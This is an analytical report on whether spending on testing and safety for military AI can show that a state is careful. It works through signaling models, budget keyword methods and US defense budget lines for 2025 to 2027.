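The harder problem is that testing also makes weapons work better. A test that shows a drone losing its target in smoke helps engineers fix the drone, and even a careless state wants drones that hit their targets. The table adds this benefit to the example, equally for both states.

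| Value of better weapons per dollar of testing | Careless state's net cost of spending $120 million | Does it copy the careful state? | Spending needed to tell the two apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 million | No | Over $100 million |
| 30 cents | $84 million | Yes | Over $143 million |
| 80 cents | $24 million | Yes | Over $500 million |
| $1 | Nothing | Yes | No amount is enough |

In the bottom row, testing pays for itself, so a careless state would fund it even if it didn't care about its reputation. A large testing budget then shows that a state wants effective weapons, which outsiders could have guessed.

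Each further round of testing probably adds less to combat performance. Early trials expose faults that would lose battles, and any competent army pays for them. Later trials might check whether a drone mistakes an ambulance for an army truck once in ten thousand sightings, or whether a tired operator can still overrule it. These trials add little combat power, so a careless state is more likely to skip them. Spending is therefore useful evidence of care when it exceeds what a state would want for performance alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar point about research on getting AI models to follow written rules. Developers and governments want that research anyway, so paying for it may prove little about a state's restraint unless the state also publicly commits to restraint.

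### What one budget adds to the odds

Real states will not divide into careful and careless as neatly as the two in the example. Some careful states are poor, and some careless ones inherit good test ranges from earlier governments. A budget can still change the odds that a state is careful, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

Take a state whose published principles leave an outsider undecided, with even odds that it is careful. Suppose that 70 percent of careful states have a high safety share and so do 40 percent of careless ones. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the state turns out to have a high share, the probability that it is careful is

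(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64.

If a state has a low share, the probability that it is careful falls to 0.15 / 0.45, or about 33 percent. An outsider who relied on the budget alone, calling every high-share state careful and every low-share state careless, would be right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

The starting odds matter as much as the budget. If a state's record suggests only a 20 percent chance that it is careful, a high safety share raises that to about 30 percent, so the state is still probably careless. A second year of high spending is usually not independent evidence, because ministries build each budget on the previous one. If it were, it would raise the original 64 percent to about 75 percent.

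The two-type model explains where percentages like these come from. Under perfect separation, all careful states and no careless ones would have a high testing share, so the budget alone would identify a state's type. But testing also produces better weapons, and as these repay more of its cost, more careless states buy it. The proportion of careless states with a high share then rises from 40 percent toward the careful states' 70 percent. If it reaches 70, the budget doesn't change the odds that a state is careful.

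### Money that a government can take back

A legislature can cut next year what it granted this year. In Quek's analysis of installment costs, a state is locked into its payments if stopping would cost more than continuing. Otherwise it may stop, and observers should discount its promise accordingly. Quek suggests that such a state may need to bind itself in some other way to be believed. States can stop most spending on testing. The Pentagon, for example, asked to cut its independent test office by two thirds in a single year.

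Observers also learn from spending about the officials in charge now, who may not be there long. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Most signaling models assume that a state's character stays fixed, but its leaders and their aims change. A minister who likes testing may hand over to one who thinks it slows the army down.

These objections limit how far ahead a budget can predict, but they apply more strongly to promises. A government can abandon a declaration without losing anything, but it can't recover money already spent on a test range. The United States, for example, declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM text after years of promoting similar norms. A ministry that dismisses its testers also needs years to train new ones, so a cut is evidence about later years too. Where a statute protects the testers, as in the United States, officials can underfund the office but can't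 abolish it without the legislature.

### Spending that looks like a threat

A rival may see a new AI test range and conclude that new AI weapons are coming. Patell and Guest warn that even rules could be misread this way. If the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons to show restraint, other states might infer that it had learned of some new AI capability and speed up their own programs. Patell and Guest see the same risk in closer oversight of secret AI weapons programs, but they expect the benefits to outweigh it because closer oversight is weak evidence of an overwhelming new weapon.

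A rival wants to know how strong the army will be, so a test range alarms it however careful the owner is. That alarm doesn't make the share of the budget spent on safety any less useful to someone forecasting how the army will use what it has. It helps both the rival and the forecaster if the ministry publishes what it is testing for, because trials of whether operators can switch a drone off are less menacing than trials of how many tanks it can hit. CSET recommends that governments include signals of this sort in war games and in talks with competitors, so that each side learns how the other reads them.

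Alarm abroad can still make budgets less reliable as evidence. If publishing a testing budget would lead a neighbor to build up its arms, a careful state has a reason to hide its testing in a classified account. Outsiders would then see a low share of spending on safety and wrongly conclude that the state is careless.

### Reassurance is harder than threatening

Fearon's and Quek's main examples concern states that want others to believe they will fight, but a state that pays for safety usually wants to reassure others. Yoder's *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) argues that reassurance is systematically harder, and gives three reasons.

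A rising power has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. American observers in the early 2000s could not tell whether China was cooperating because its aims were friendly or because it was waiting until it was stronger. Similarly, an army that lags in AI might fund testing and sign declarations only until it catches up.

Even a sincere state also has to give up some security to reassure others through restraint. A leader who really means to fight, by contrast, loses nothing by staking a reputation on the threat, because that leader will not back down. In the two-type example, suppose that the only convincing proof was a test range costing $300 million. The careful state's net cost would be $120 million, more than the $100 million it stood to gain, so neither state would build the range and outsiders could not tell them apart. A state at war may face this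 problem constantly, because every month of testing delays a weapon it needs. Rosenstock notes a similar problem for AI companies, where an expensive signal may be incompatible with staying competitive.

Yoder's remaining difficulty is that observers may not know the aim behind an action. China could be pushing into the South China Sea for natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national pride, and the United States would worry about some of these far more than others. Testing is ambiguous in the same way. A ministry may test its drones because it fears killing civilians or hitting its own troops, or because foreign buyers ask for certificates.

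Experiments that Yoder cites suggest that tying hands helps less with assurances than with threats, because the public punished leaders less, or not at all, for breaking assurances. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment that points the other way. If Yoder's evidence is more reliable, a promise to test AI weapons would bind a government only weakly, even if voters knew about it.

Patell and Guest study the hardest case, in which AI might let the United States dominate its rivals outright. They prove that sunk costs cannot separate a restrained state from an aggressive one in their model. The aggressive state gains more from being trusted, since trust lets it build up its power undisturbed and then use it, so it will spend whatever the restrained state spends. The two-type example fails in the same way if being believed is worth $500 million to the careless state and still $100 million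 to the careful one. The careful state would have to spend over $500 million to distinguish itself, at a net cost of more than $200 million, so it would not try.

This result probably does not extend to ordinary safety spending. A state that tests its drones carelessly saves time and money, but it would not gain a prize like world domination by persuading others to trust its testing. A state can also test its weapons carefully and still intend to attack its neighbor with them, so a forecaster of safety does not need much of the reassurance that the neighbor needs. Yoder also does not call reassurance impossible. One remedy in the article is for the worried state to mildly oppose a rising power whatever that power does, which leaves a hostile state with less to gain from pretending to be friendly.

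Governments also have little reason at present to inflate their testing budgets to impress other states. Legislators, contractors and the armed services compete for this money, so a ministry that did so would have to take funds from someone at home who wanted them. As long as that holds, a testing budget works more like one of Jervis's indices than like a message. Governments would have more reason to inflate it if allies or arms buyers began to rank states by the share of spending that goes to safety.

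## How can safety spending be found in a defense budget?

To calculate a state's safety share, an analyst has to know how much the state spends on military AI and how much it spends on checking that AI. Defense budgets rarely list either amount, so analysts search budget documents for words that suggest AI, read the descriptions of the matching lines, and sort the money by purpose.

### From budget lines to a percentage

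The choice of documents limits what an analyst can find. In the United States, the most detailed budget documents are the justification books that the armed services send Congress to explain their research requests. These books divide the money into program elements, then projects, then smaller tasks. Most entries have a description and a dollar amount.

Research budget books leave out the cost of running AI after an armed force adopts it, which is often paid from operation and maintenance accounts. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, warned that tight funding in those accounts could stall the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Contract records cover more kinds of spending and show what officials have actually committed, but they include only a brief description of each purchase and omit the salaries of government testers.

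The analyst then needs search terms. "Unmanned" will match drones that a person steers by remote control, while "deep learning" will miss a program whose manager wrote only "target recognition". The terms also go out of date, so a list from 2020 needs additions such as "large language model".

Each matching line then goes into one of three groups. Capability lines pay for AI that does a military job, such as software that finds tanks in a drone's video feed. Testing and assurance lines pay people to check such software. Safety research lines pay for knowledge that could make many systems more reliable, such as why image-recognition software mistakes a painted pattern for a vehicle. Two people should sort the lines separately, because their disagreements will show which descriptions are ambiguous.

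Suppose a ministry spends $900 million on building AI systems, $40 million on testing them and $20 million on safety research. Another $100 million goes to a program that builds and tests a targeting model, and the budget does not divide the money between the two. If the whole $100 million pays for building, the ratio of safety spending, including testing, to building spending is 60 / 1,000, or 6 percent. If it all pays for testing, the ratio is 160 / 900, or about 18 percent, so one vague budget description can nearly triple the result.

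### CSET's study of the 2020 research budget

In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) ran keyword searches on the fiscal 2020 budget justification books of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The searches covered basic, applied and advanced research, which are early stages of development. The data therefore include little spending on the tests used to decide whether a weapon enters service.

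The books held 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 components, the researchers' term for tasks within a project. The researchers searched the descriptions with one list of terms for autonomy and another for AI. They classified 789 components as related to autonomy and 287 as related to AI, with 198 in both groups. The autonomy list was broad and included "algorithm" and "automatic", which could match a radar-processing project unrelated to autonomous weapons.

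Konaev and colleagues added up the money in three ways. Their figures for the services and DARPA give these totals for fiscal 2018 to 2020:

| Method | AI | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Add the matching components | $5.9 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Add the matching program elements | $5.9 billion | $14.3 billion |
| Maximum: matching program elements, plus matching projects and components found elsewhere | $11.6 billion | $23.4 billion |

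The component totals are probably too low, because some projects do not break down their costs that far. The program-element totals include unrelated work but miss AI projects inside programs whose descriptions do not mention AI. The two methods give the same AI total by coincidence. For advanced research, the components add up to $1.3 billion and the program elements to only $0.2 billion, while for DARPA the program elements add up to about twice as much as the components.

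Counting AI programs by their descriptions can be misleading. The Air Force's University Research Initiatives, worth $1.15 billion over seven years, was counted as an AI program because its description listed AI alongside nanotechnology and many other research topics, even though none of its six components mentioned AI.

The safety share depends heavily on how AI spending is counted. For fiscal 2020, the study's figures for AI are $2.0 billion by program element and $4.1 billion at the maximum. The Pentagon's headline figure for AI and machine learning that year was $927 million, covering its joint AI center and Project Maven, an image-recognition program. If the Pentagon had spent $100 million on AI safety, that would have been 11 percent of its headline figure, 5 percent of the program-element figure and 2 percent of the maximum.

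### Trust and reliability

In the study's best-known finding, only 18 of the 789 autonomy components (about 2 percent) and 11 of the 287 AI components (about 4 percent) mentioned the word "trust". Trust matters for safety because operators can trust a machine too much or too little. Konaev and colleagues cite investigations that partly blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" for friendly-fire deaths involving the Patriot air-defense system in 2003.

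Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) repeated the counts in *Trusted Partners*, a companion report on human-machine teams, but noted that other descriptions used words that signal related research, such as "reliability", "robustness" and "assurance". They suggested that the gap exists because trust is hard to measure and because defense researchers tend to work on making the machine dependable rather than on how people come to rely on it. A low count for "trust" is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon neglected safety research.

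Neither report counted how many components mentioned reliability. The 2020 team decided a keyword search would produce too many false matches, because military writers use words such as "robust" and "security" all the time. One Army component, for example, was meant to give soldiers and AI agents "greater team resilience with robust and adaptive performance", which describes fighting ability at least as much as safety.

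The team instead read the hundreds of program descriptions and concluded that most did not mention safety or security features. Experts they consulted, some in the Pentagon, largely agreed. The researchers did find programs devoted to safety and security, with DARPA in the lead. DARPA sought ways to assure autonomous systems through its Assured Autonomy program and to protect AI from deception through another.

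This judgment rests on short public descriptions, and a program manager may run careful tests without mentioning them. The Pentagon published these budget books in March 2019, 11 months before it adopted its AI principles, so they can serve as a baseline. Finding out whether spending changed afterward would require the same search of later books, including those for 2025 to 2027.

### The missing total

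In December 2020 Congress told the Pentagon to list its AI activities. The department's joint AI center replied in April 2021 with 685 budget accounts that included AI work. It could not give their total funding because the budget had no separate line for AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The list left out classified work and activities funded through operation and maintenance, and officials could not estimate how many activities were missing. GAO also surveyed 39 defense organizations and found no consistent definition of AI.

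The Pentagon accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations. GAO has since closed six, including one for common terminology and one for a roadmap for collecting AI budget data. The roadmap does not provide an AI budget total. The seventh recommendation, that the department define who is responsible for what in joint AI work, was still open at GAO's last update, which covers events up to August 2025.

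GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) suggests that the Pentagon still lacks complete data on its own research. An official in the Pentagon's research office estimated that the office's data covers only 70 to 80 percent of the services' technology projects. Officials there said the services worry about how the office will use the data, while Air Force officials said it already receives more than it can analyze. The office has begun a pilot program to extract spending by technology directly from the services' budget submissions, but it has not decided how to count a project that belongs to two technology areas. An AI display that helps an operator understand a drone might be such a project.

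GAO suggested that Congress let the research office certify whether the services' research budgets are adequate. The services objected that this would cause delays and extra work. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 authorization act includes a section on reviewing and certifying budgets for some kinds of research. Another Pentagon body, the Test Resource Management Center, already has this power over test budgets. If it declines to certify one as adequate, the service or the Secretary of Defense must tell Congress what they will do about it. Its reviews cover all testing, not only AI testing, but a refusal to certify would be better evidence of underfunded testing than a keyword count.

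Journalists and researchers have published their own totals. Fortune's *The U.S. defense and homeland security departments have paid $700 million* (2024) used public contract awards, while Medill on the Hill's *Data and decisions* (2026) cited the Pentagon's budget request. Denford, Dawson and Desouza searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counted AI-driven programs, drawing on Toh and Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026).

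| Source | What the total covers | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Pentagon contracts for AI projects | About two years to October 2024 | $670 million |
| Medill on the Hill | Pentagon request for AI programs | Fiscal 2025 | $1.8 billion |
| Denford and colleagues | Money obligated under AI contracts, all federal agencies | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion |
| Denford and colleagues | Potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts | September 2023 to March 2026 | $90.7 billion |
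| Brennan Center | Pentagon money for AI-driven programs, excluding secret ones and those where AI's role is unclear | Since 2016 | At least $75 billion |

The largest figure for a contract is its potential value, which is what the government could spend if it placed every order and used every option. Across all agencies, officials had obligated only about 8 percent of the potential value. An analyst who compares the potential value of AI weapons contracts with yearly appropriations for testing will therefore find a tiny safety share, which is weak evidence of how officials behave.

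Counting people instead of dollars doesn't avoid these problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify which of its staff work on AI.

### Errors and their direction

AI embedded in larger weapons usually makes safety's share of AI spending look too high. GAO noted that the Pentagon's rules for reporting AI investments exempted programs embedded in weapon systems because officials could not readily identify them in the budget. An analyst who misses the targeting software in a missile program undercounts the state's AI spending and overstates the share that goes to testing. Counting the whole missile program makes that share look too low, because spending on rocket motors then counts as AI spending.

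The safety share of spending looks too low when safety work is funded inside program budgets. Managers often pay for tests and development from the same money, and their descriptions may not mention the tests. As a result, a state that follows good practice by putting a tester on every engineering team may look less careful than one that tests only at the end, in a separate office with its own budget line.

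Secret spending can make the published safety share too high or too low. At its lower estimate, the ministry above spends $60 million on safety and $1 billion on building AI, a share of 6 percent. If it also spends $500 million on secret AI systems and nothing on checking them, its true share is 4 percent. If it spends another $100 million on secret tests of those systems, the true share is about 11 percent. The published share is probably more often too high, because fewer independent testers can get access to secret programs. In the United States, the missing spending includes that of the intelligence agencies, several of which belong to the Pentagon. The congressional committees set their funding in a classified annex, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal 2026.

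Officials can also relabel programs without changing the work. Konaev and colleagues warned that managers may add AI terms to programs that contain little AI, which inflates AI spending and lowers the safety share. Relabeling debugging as assurance raises the safety share instead. A June 2025 presentation from a Pentagon technology office listed "Warfighter Trust" among the focus areas for AI and autonomy (Sablon 2025), which gives managers a reason to use the phrase when they ask for money. A new count of "trust" could therefore rise without any new research, though it could also rise because the Pentagon took the earlier criticism seriously. To tell which, the analyst can compare entries for the same program over several years. If the description changes but the tasks, staff and dollar amounts stay the same, the manager has probably only relabeled the work.

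When the Pentagon buys a commercial AI model, the company has often tested it at its own expense, and no defense budget includes that cost. The safety share then understates how much checking the model has received. The price also leaves out most of what the company spent building the model, which partly offsets this effect. The company's tests may not cover military uses, so an analyst shouldn't simply add their cost to the ministry's total. GAO, reviewing how federal agencies buy AI, reported concerns that vendors may train models on flawed data and that a model's performance may worsen over time. An agency therefore needs money for its own tests after the purchase. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and spending on that work would belong in the safety share.

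Congress may also refuse part of a request. The safety share calculated from the request is then too low if Congress cut AI weapons and too high if it cut tests. After sending Congress its 2026 request, the Pentagon identified more than $50 billion in further needs, but appropriators did not fund most of them, according to Breaking Defense's *FY26 defense bill boosts budget by $8B* (2026). Money that Congress grants can also be hard to trace. The Congressional Research Service notes that some provisions of the 2025 reconciliation act did not specify whether the money was for procurement, research or construction, and that no accompanying statement tied it to budget lines. Analysts have to rely on the Pentagon's plan to learn which AI programs received the money.

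### Rules for comparing states

Some of these errors matter less when an analyst follows one state over time with the same method, because a program that never lists its testing costs separately will distort each year's safety share in a similar way. Comparing states requires more care because each ministry keeps its accounts and describes its spending differently.

1. Use the same stage of the budget for every state. Do not compare one state's request with another's actual spending, or a contract's ceiling with a yearly appropriation.
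2. Compare only the kinds of accounts that all the states publish. If one publishes research budgets but not maintenance budgets, leave maintenance out for the others too.
3. Choose the search terms before looking at the totals, have people who know each country's budget language translate them, and publish the list.
4. Read the matching descriptions, and count testing inside weapons programs wherever the documents allow it.
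5. Report a low and a high estimate, and call one state's share larger only if the two ranges do not overlap.
6. Treat classified spending as unknown, not as zero. Where a state publishes too little to support even a range, as China probably does, use other evidence such as procurement notices instead of calculating a share.

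## What do US budgets for 2025 to 2027 show?

The United States publishes enough detail for an outsider to try this arithmetic on a real budget. Most of the numbers come from two Pentagon documents from April 2026. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists research lines by title, with the amounts for 2025, 2026 and the 2027 request. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the proposed uses of the $350 billion in mandatory money.

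The table shows the two largest AI requests and three budget lines that fund test ranges and equipment shared across the armed services. Amounts are in millions of dollars and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 discretionary request | 2027 mandatory request | 2027 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | None | 226 | 1,000 | 53,600 | 54,600 |
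| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| Test and Evaluation Science and Technology | 305 | 1,674 | 3,834 | None | 3,834 |
| Central Test and Evaluation Investment program | 804 | 808 | 1,154 | None | 1,154 |
| Joint Mission Environment Test Capability | 192 | 440 | 235 | None | 235 |
| The three test lines together | 1,301 | 2,921 | 5,223 | None | 5,223 |

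The Pentagon launched the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 to expand its use of drones and other autonomous systems. The group's 2027 request is about 240 times its 2026 funding and accounts for 41 percent of the growth in the whole RDT&E request. Even so, Trimble's Aviation Week article *Debrief* described the group as little known.

Part of that jump comes from looking at a single budget line. In 2026, a separate line for developing unmanned systems received $1.0 billion from the 2025 reconciliation act, but the Pentagon wants only $37 million for it in 2027. Together, the two lines would grow about 44-fold.

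The 2026 column is also uncertain because part of it is the Pentagon's plan for its reconciliation money, and that plan has changed. The rest comes from Congress's 2026 defense appropriations act, which became law on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year, according to the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026). In mid-2025 the department expected to put $37.1 billion of reconciliation money into RDT&E. By April 2026 it planned to put in $65.5 billion, including $21.1 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program. Reconciliation money makes up all of the autonomy group's 2026 funding and a third of the funding for the three test lines.

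### What the autonomy money would buy

The Pentagon calls the $53.6 billion in mandatory money "Drone Dominance" and divides it into five parts.

| Part of the request | Billions of dollars | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | 16.9 | Unmanned systems for use in the air, on land, on the water and under it |
| Defense against unmanned systems | 14.4 | Fixed and mobile defenses and interceptors at more than 250 sites |
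| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, container platforms and commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software, control layers and interfaces that let systems work together |
| Force generation | 4.3 | Personnel, exercises and upkeep, to produce operators and commanders |

Only the collaborative autonomy money, about 8 percent of the total, would go mainly to software. Most of the request would buy drones, protect bases from them or move them. Yet the Pentagon's table puts all $53.6 billion under prototypes, a research category, so someone who reads only the research budget could mistake it for AI research spending. The Department of War also calls the request a "multi-year investment", so comparing all of it with one year of test funding may exaggerate the gap.

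Some of this money could make autonomous weapons safer. The force generation money would train the operators on whom human control depends. The collaborative autonomy money would pay to develop and test software in parallel while units try it on real systems. This could let engineers find faults early, but troops could also get the software before anyone outside the program has checked it.

The published description of the $102.5 billion request for AI and autonomy mentions testing once and does not mention safety or assurance. Elsewhere in the same document, the Pentagon lists "rigorous, realistic testing and evaluation" of every component among the aims of Golden Dome. This contrast is suggestive but weak evidence, because many details of the drone request are classified and the published justification is a few paragraphs rather than a test plan.

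The $46.0 billion for Sovereign AI Infrastructure would pay to replace scattered clusters of AI chips, which offices have bought as needed, with a system the government mostly owns. The system would include a central training facility, regional computing centers at home and abroad, and small data centers in containers for use near the front. None of this money appears among the research lines. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), which covers only procurement and RDT&E money, lists $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". If the two labels refer to the same project, the remaining $16.5 billion may be in accounts the report leaves out, such as operation and maintenance.

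The share of computing center spending that goes to safety is hard to estimate because the same chips could train a targeting model or run simulated attacks to find out when that model fails. The Pentagon gives no breakdown between the two uses.

### How much of the test money concerns AI?

The three test lines quadruple between 2025 and 2027, which might look like strong evidence of care. Most of the increase is in Test and Evaluation Science and Technology, which pays for new ways of testing weapons and grows more than twelvefold. HigherGov's *Test & Evaluation Science & Technology*, a summary of the 2026 request, describes six projects in this line:

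- nuclear testing, including the effects of electromagnetic pulses
- high-speed systems, including converting RQ-4 and MQ-9 drones to collect data from hypersonic flights
- more efficient use of radio frequencies for test data
- electronic warfare
- advanced instruments
- a new test bed for hypersonic weapons, using commercial rockets and reusable vehicles

None of the six projects is mainly about AI, and two are wholly or largely about hypersonic flight. AI comes up only in the electronic warfare project, which invests in "artificial intelligence integration". That could mean testing AI or using AI to run tests. The instruments project would collect data on unmanned systems and new munitions.

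In 2023 Congress added $76.25 million to the line for a project called "Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Test", according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023). Congress also added $298.5 million to the project that now covers electronic warfare testing. Spending on the whole line was $968.7 million that year, so the AI addition was about 8 percent of the total. HigherGov's summary does not list the AI project for 2026. The Pentagon may have ended the project or merged it into the others, or the summary may be incomplete.

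Growth looks smaller when measured from 2023 instead of 2025, because the budget line fell to $416 million in 2024 and $305 million in 2025. The 2027 request is about four times the 2023 amount.

The Central Test and Evaluation Investment program builds and upgrades test facilities that several services need. HigherGov's *Central Test and Evaluation Investment Development (CTEIP)* lists autonomy as one of eight priorities, along with hypersonics, directed energy, cyber and nuclear effects. The published summary does not give an amount for each. The remaining line, the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability, links distant test sites so they can run trials together. It is not specific to AI, though a trial of drones from several services would need such links.

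Shared test money does reach some AI projects. The Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon body that reviews test budgets, paid for upgrades to the X-62, a modified F-16 fighter flown by AI software. Kohler reported in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Air Force's test pilot school ran two accelerated test programs on the X-62 in April 2026. In one, AI steered the aircraft using data from an infrared sensor. Engineers use the X-62 to develop AI pilots as well as check them, so the upgrades could reasonably count as spending on either capability or testing.

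The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, agrees that the current ranges are not enough. It lists unmanned systems among the areas where the department lacks test capability, along with cyber, space and long-range weapons, and wants to recruit testers with AI skills. Because safety rules, security, cost and logistics limit live trials, it also calls for simulations checked against reality.

The request puts far more money into ranges and instruments than into the people who oversee tests. DOT&E's budget would shrink by two thirds, and the line for overseeing developmental testing would stay nearly flat, at $36 million in 2025, $37 million in 2026 and $35 million in 2027. A new range for hypersonic missiles would not help an inspector judge whether a drone's software has been trained or tested on enough examples of civilian vehicles such as tractors.

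### Ten to one, or one to five

Dividing the autonomy group's 2027 request by the three test lines gives

54.6 / 5.2 ≈ 10.5.

On this measure the Pentagon wants to spend about ten dollars on autonomy for each dollar on shared testing. Without the mandatory money, the calculation is

1.0 / 5.2 ≈ 0.2,

so it wants to spend five dollars on testing for each dollar on autonomy. Both results come from the same documents. Adding the Sovereign AI Infrastructure request would raise the first ratio to about 19.

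The second ratio is too low because other budget lines besides the group's also fund autonomy. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft has a discretionary request of $2.58 billion, and the Congressional Research Service lists another $0.58 billion for uncrewed undersea vehicles and $0.38 billion for uncrewed surface vessels. The first ratio would fall by about half if all the collaborative autonomy money counted as testing. Neither ratio excludes the large share of test money that is unrelated to AI. A rough guess, based on the 8 percent in 2023 and the investment program's eight priorities, is that a tenth of test money is related to AI.

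| What counts as autonomy | What counts as testing | Autonomy dollars per test dollar |
|---|---|---|
| The group's full request, $54.6 billion | All three test lines, $5.2 billion | 10.5 |
| The group's full request without collaborative autonomy, $50.1 billion | The test lines plus collaborative autonomy, $9.7 billion | 5.2 |
| The group's discretionary request, $1.0 billion | All three test lines, $5.2 billion | 0.2 |
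| Discretionary requests for the group, the combat drone and uncrewed vessels, $4.5 billion | All three test lines, $5.2 billion | 0.9 |
| The group's full request, $54.6 billion | A tenth of the test lines, $0.5 billion | 105 |
| The group's discretionary request, $1.0 billion | A tenth of the test lines, $0.5 billion | 1.9 |

The highest figure in the table is more than 500 times the lowest. No single row gives the true safety share, and the table leaves out tests that weapons programs fund from their own budgets, which may well be most of the important testing.

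The full request is better evidence of what the administration wants, but the discretionary request better indicates what the Pentagon is likely to have, since Congress passes an appropriations act every year, if late, and does not have to pass a reconciliation act. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said in April 2026 that the mandatory money was for one-time increases and would give the department more freedom over when to commit it. The test lines, by contrast, depend entirely on ordinary appropriations in 2027, although a third of their 2026 money came from reconciliation. Officials may have arranged this to protect test ranges because they expected Congress to reject the mandatory request, or simply because a range is a lasting expense.

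The change in the ratio over time is more informative than any single ratio. In 2026 the autonomy group had 8 cents for each dollar of shared test money, or 42 cents if the unmanned systems line is included. Under the full request it would have more than ten dollars, so purchases of autonomous systems would grow much faster than the shared capacity to test them. Unless the group paid for a great deal of its own testing, an outsider should expect more systems to reach units with less independent checking. Later evidence could show this forecast to be wrong, which makes it more useful than a general worry about priorities.

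### Lines that change their names

Funding for the main development line of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office fell from $330.3 million in 2025 to $14.1 million in 2026, with $11.2 million requested for 2027. Two smaller lines under the office's name, worth $19.2 million in 2025, have no funding in 2026 or 2027.

The Army's three research lines with "Artificial Intelligence" in their titles show a similar decline, from $52.0 million in 2025 and $68.2 million in 2026 to nothing in the 2027 request. An analyst who added these six lines would find a 97 percent drop in two years, from $402 million to $11 million, although the Pentagon prepared the largest AI request in its history over the same period.

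Other lines grew as these shrank.

| Lines, in millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the AI office's name | 350 | 14 | 11 |
| Alpha-1 Development Activities | 49 | 646 | 1,470 |
| Joint command and control ("JADC2") development and experiments | 413 | 569 | 2,110 |
| Enterprise platforms software pilot | None | 387 | 482 |
| All of these together | 811 | 1,616 | 4,073 |

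The pattern suggests that the Pentagon moved work from the AI office's lines to the others, but the table of research lines gives only titles and amounts, so it can't prove this. Joint command and control, which connects sensors, commanders and weapons, includes a lot of work that isn't AI. Building a consistent series therefore requires either tracing individual projects through the justification books or adding up the whole group of lines, which would include non-AI software.

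Budget items also have different names in different documents. The Department of War requests $2.4 billion in mandatory money for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", but no research line has that name. The money is probably in a line called Multi-Domain Joint Operations, which has a mandatory request of exactly $2.4 billion, up from total funding of $3.3 million in 2026. Another $500 million, for AI "pace setting projects" meant to show how quickly the department can adopt AI, matches the mandatory request for Alpha-1. Searching the research table for "artificial intelligence" would find neither line.

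Budget documents from the same month can give one line two different names. The R-1 lists a small Joint Staff line as "Office of the Chief Data Officer", while the Joint Staff's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 5 of 5* (2026) lists it as "Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer". The request for this line rises from $14.4 million to $67.0 million, and whether an analyst counts that as growth in AI spending depends on which document they use.

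### Looking for assurance and safety research

DARPA led the Pentagon's work on AI safety in the 2020 budget books that the CSET researchers read. Its total budget rose from $4.4 billion in 2025 to $4.8 billion in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $5.0 billion. But in 2026 it replaced most of its research budget lines with broader ones. Information and Communications Technology ($353 million in 2025) and Network-Centric Warfare Technology ($839 million) ended, and the new lines include Emerging Opportunities, Access and Awareness, and Advanced Complex Systems.

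Many of these new titles give little indication of the research they cover. HigherGov's *Warfighting Performance* describes a DARPA line that mainly covers biology and medicine, and whose 2026 request consolidates work from earlier lines. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* describes a line that combines AI and machine learning with electronics, quantum science, photonics, materials, communications and cybersecurity. DARPA requested $345.6 million for this line for 2026 and $331.0 million for 2027. A project on making AI reliable might well belong here, but the line's total doesn't show how much of this work DARPA funds.

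No defense-wide budget line, including those of DARPA and the AI office, has "AI safety" or "AI assurance" in its title. A search for "assured" finds two lines for Trusted & Assured Microelectronics, which concern computer chips and fall from $934 million in 2025 to a request of $208 million for 2027. An analyst who mistook them for AI assurance would report a 78 percent cut that was unrelated to the reliability of AI systems. A search for "safety" finds lines for aviation and missile defense.

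The AI office's spending on assurance is similarly hard to trace. After 2026 its own development line is too small to pay for much, and if Alpha-1 or another line pays for its assurance work, that isn't clear from the line's title. No defense-wide research line names the framework for assessing AI models that the 2026 defense authorization act requires. The work may still be going on under other headings.

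If a tenth of DARPA's 2027 request went to AI assurance, which is a generous assumption, that would be about $500 million. This is less than 1 percent of the autonomy group's full request and half of its discretionary request. Like the test ratio, this comparison is weak because it depends more on how Congress treats the mandatory money than on anything DARPA does.

### What Congress has granted

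Congress has often given testing more money than the Pentagon requested. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $542.8 million for the Central Test and Evaluation Investment program, according to HigherGov, and Congress appropriated $807.5 million, almost 50 percent more. Congress also provided the extra money for the 2023 AI test project. Outsiders who use test budgets to judge how careful the Pentagon itself is should subtract these additions first.

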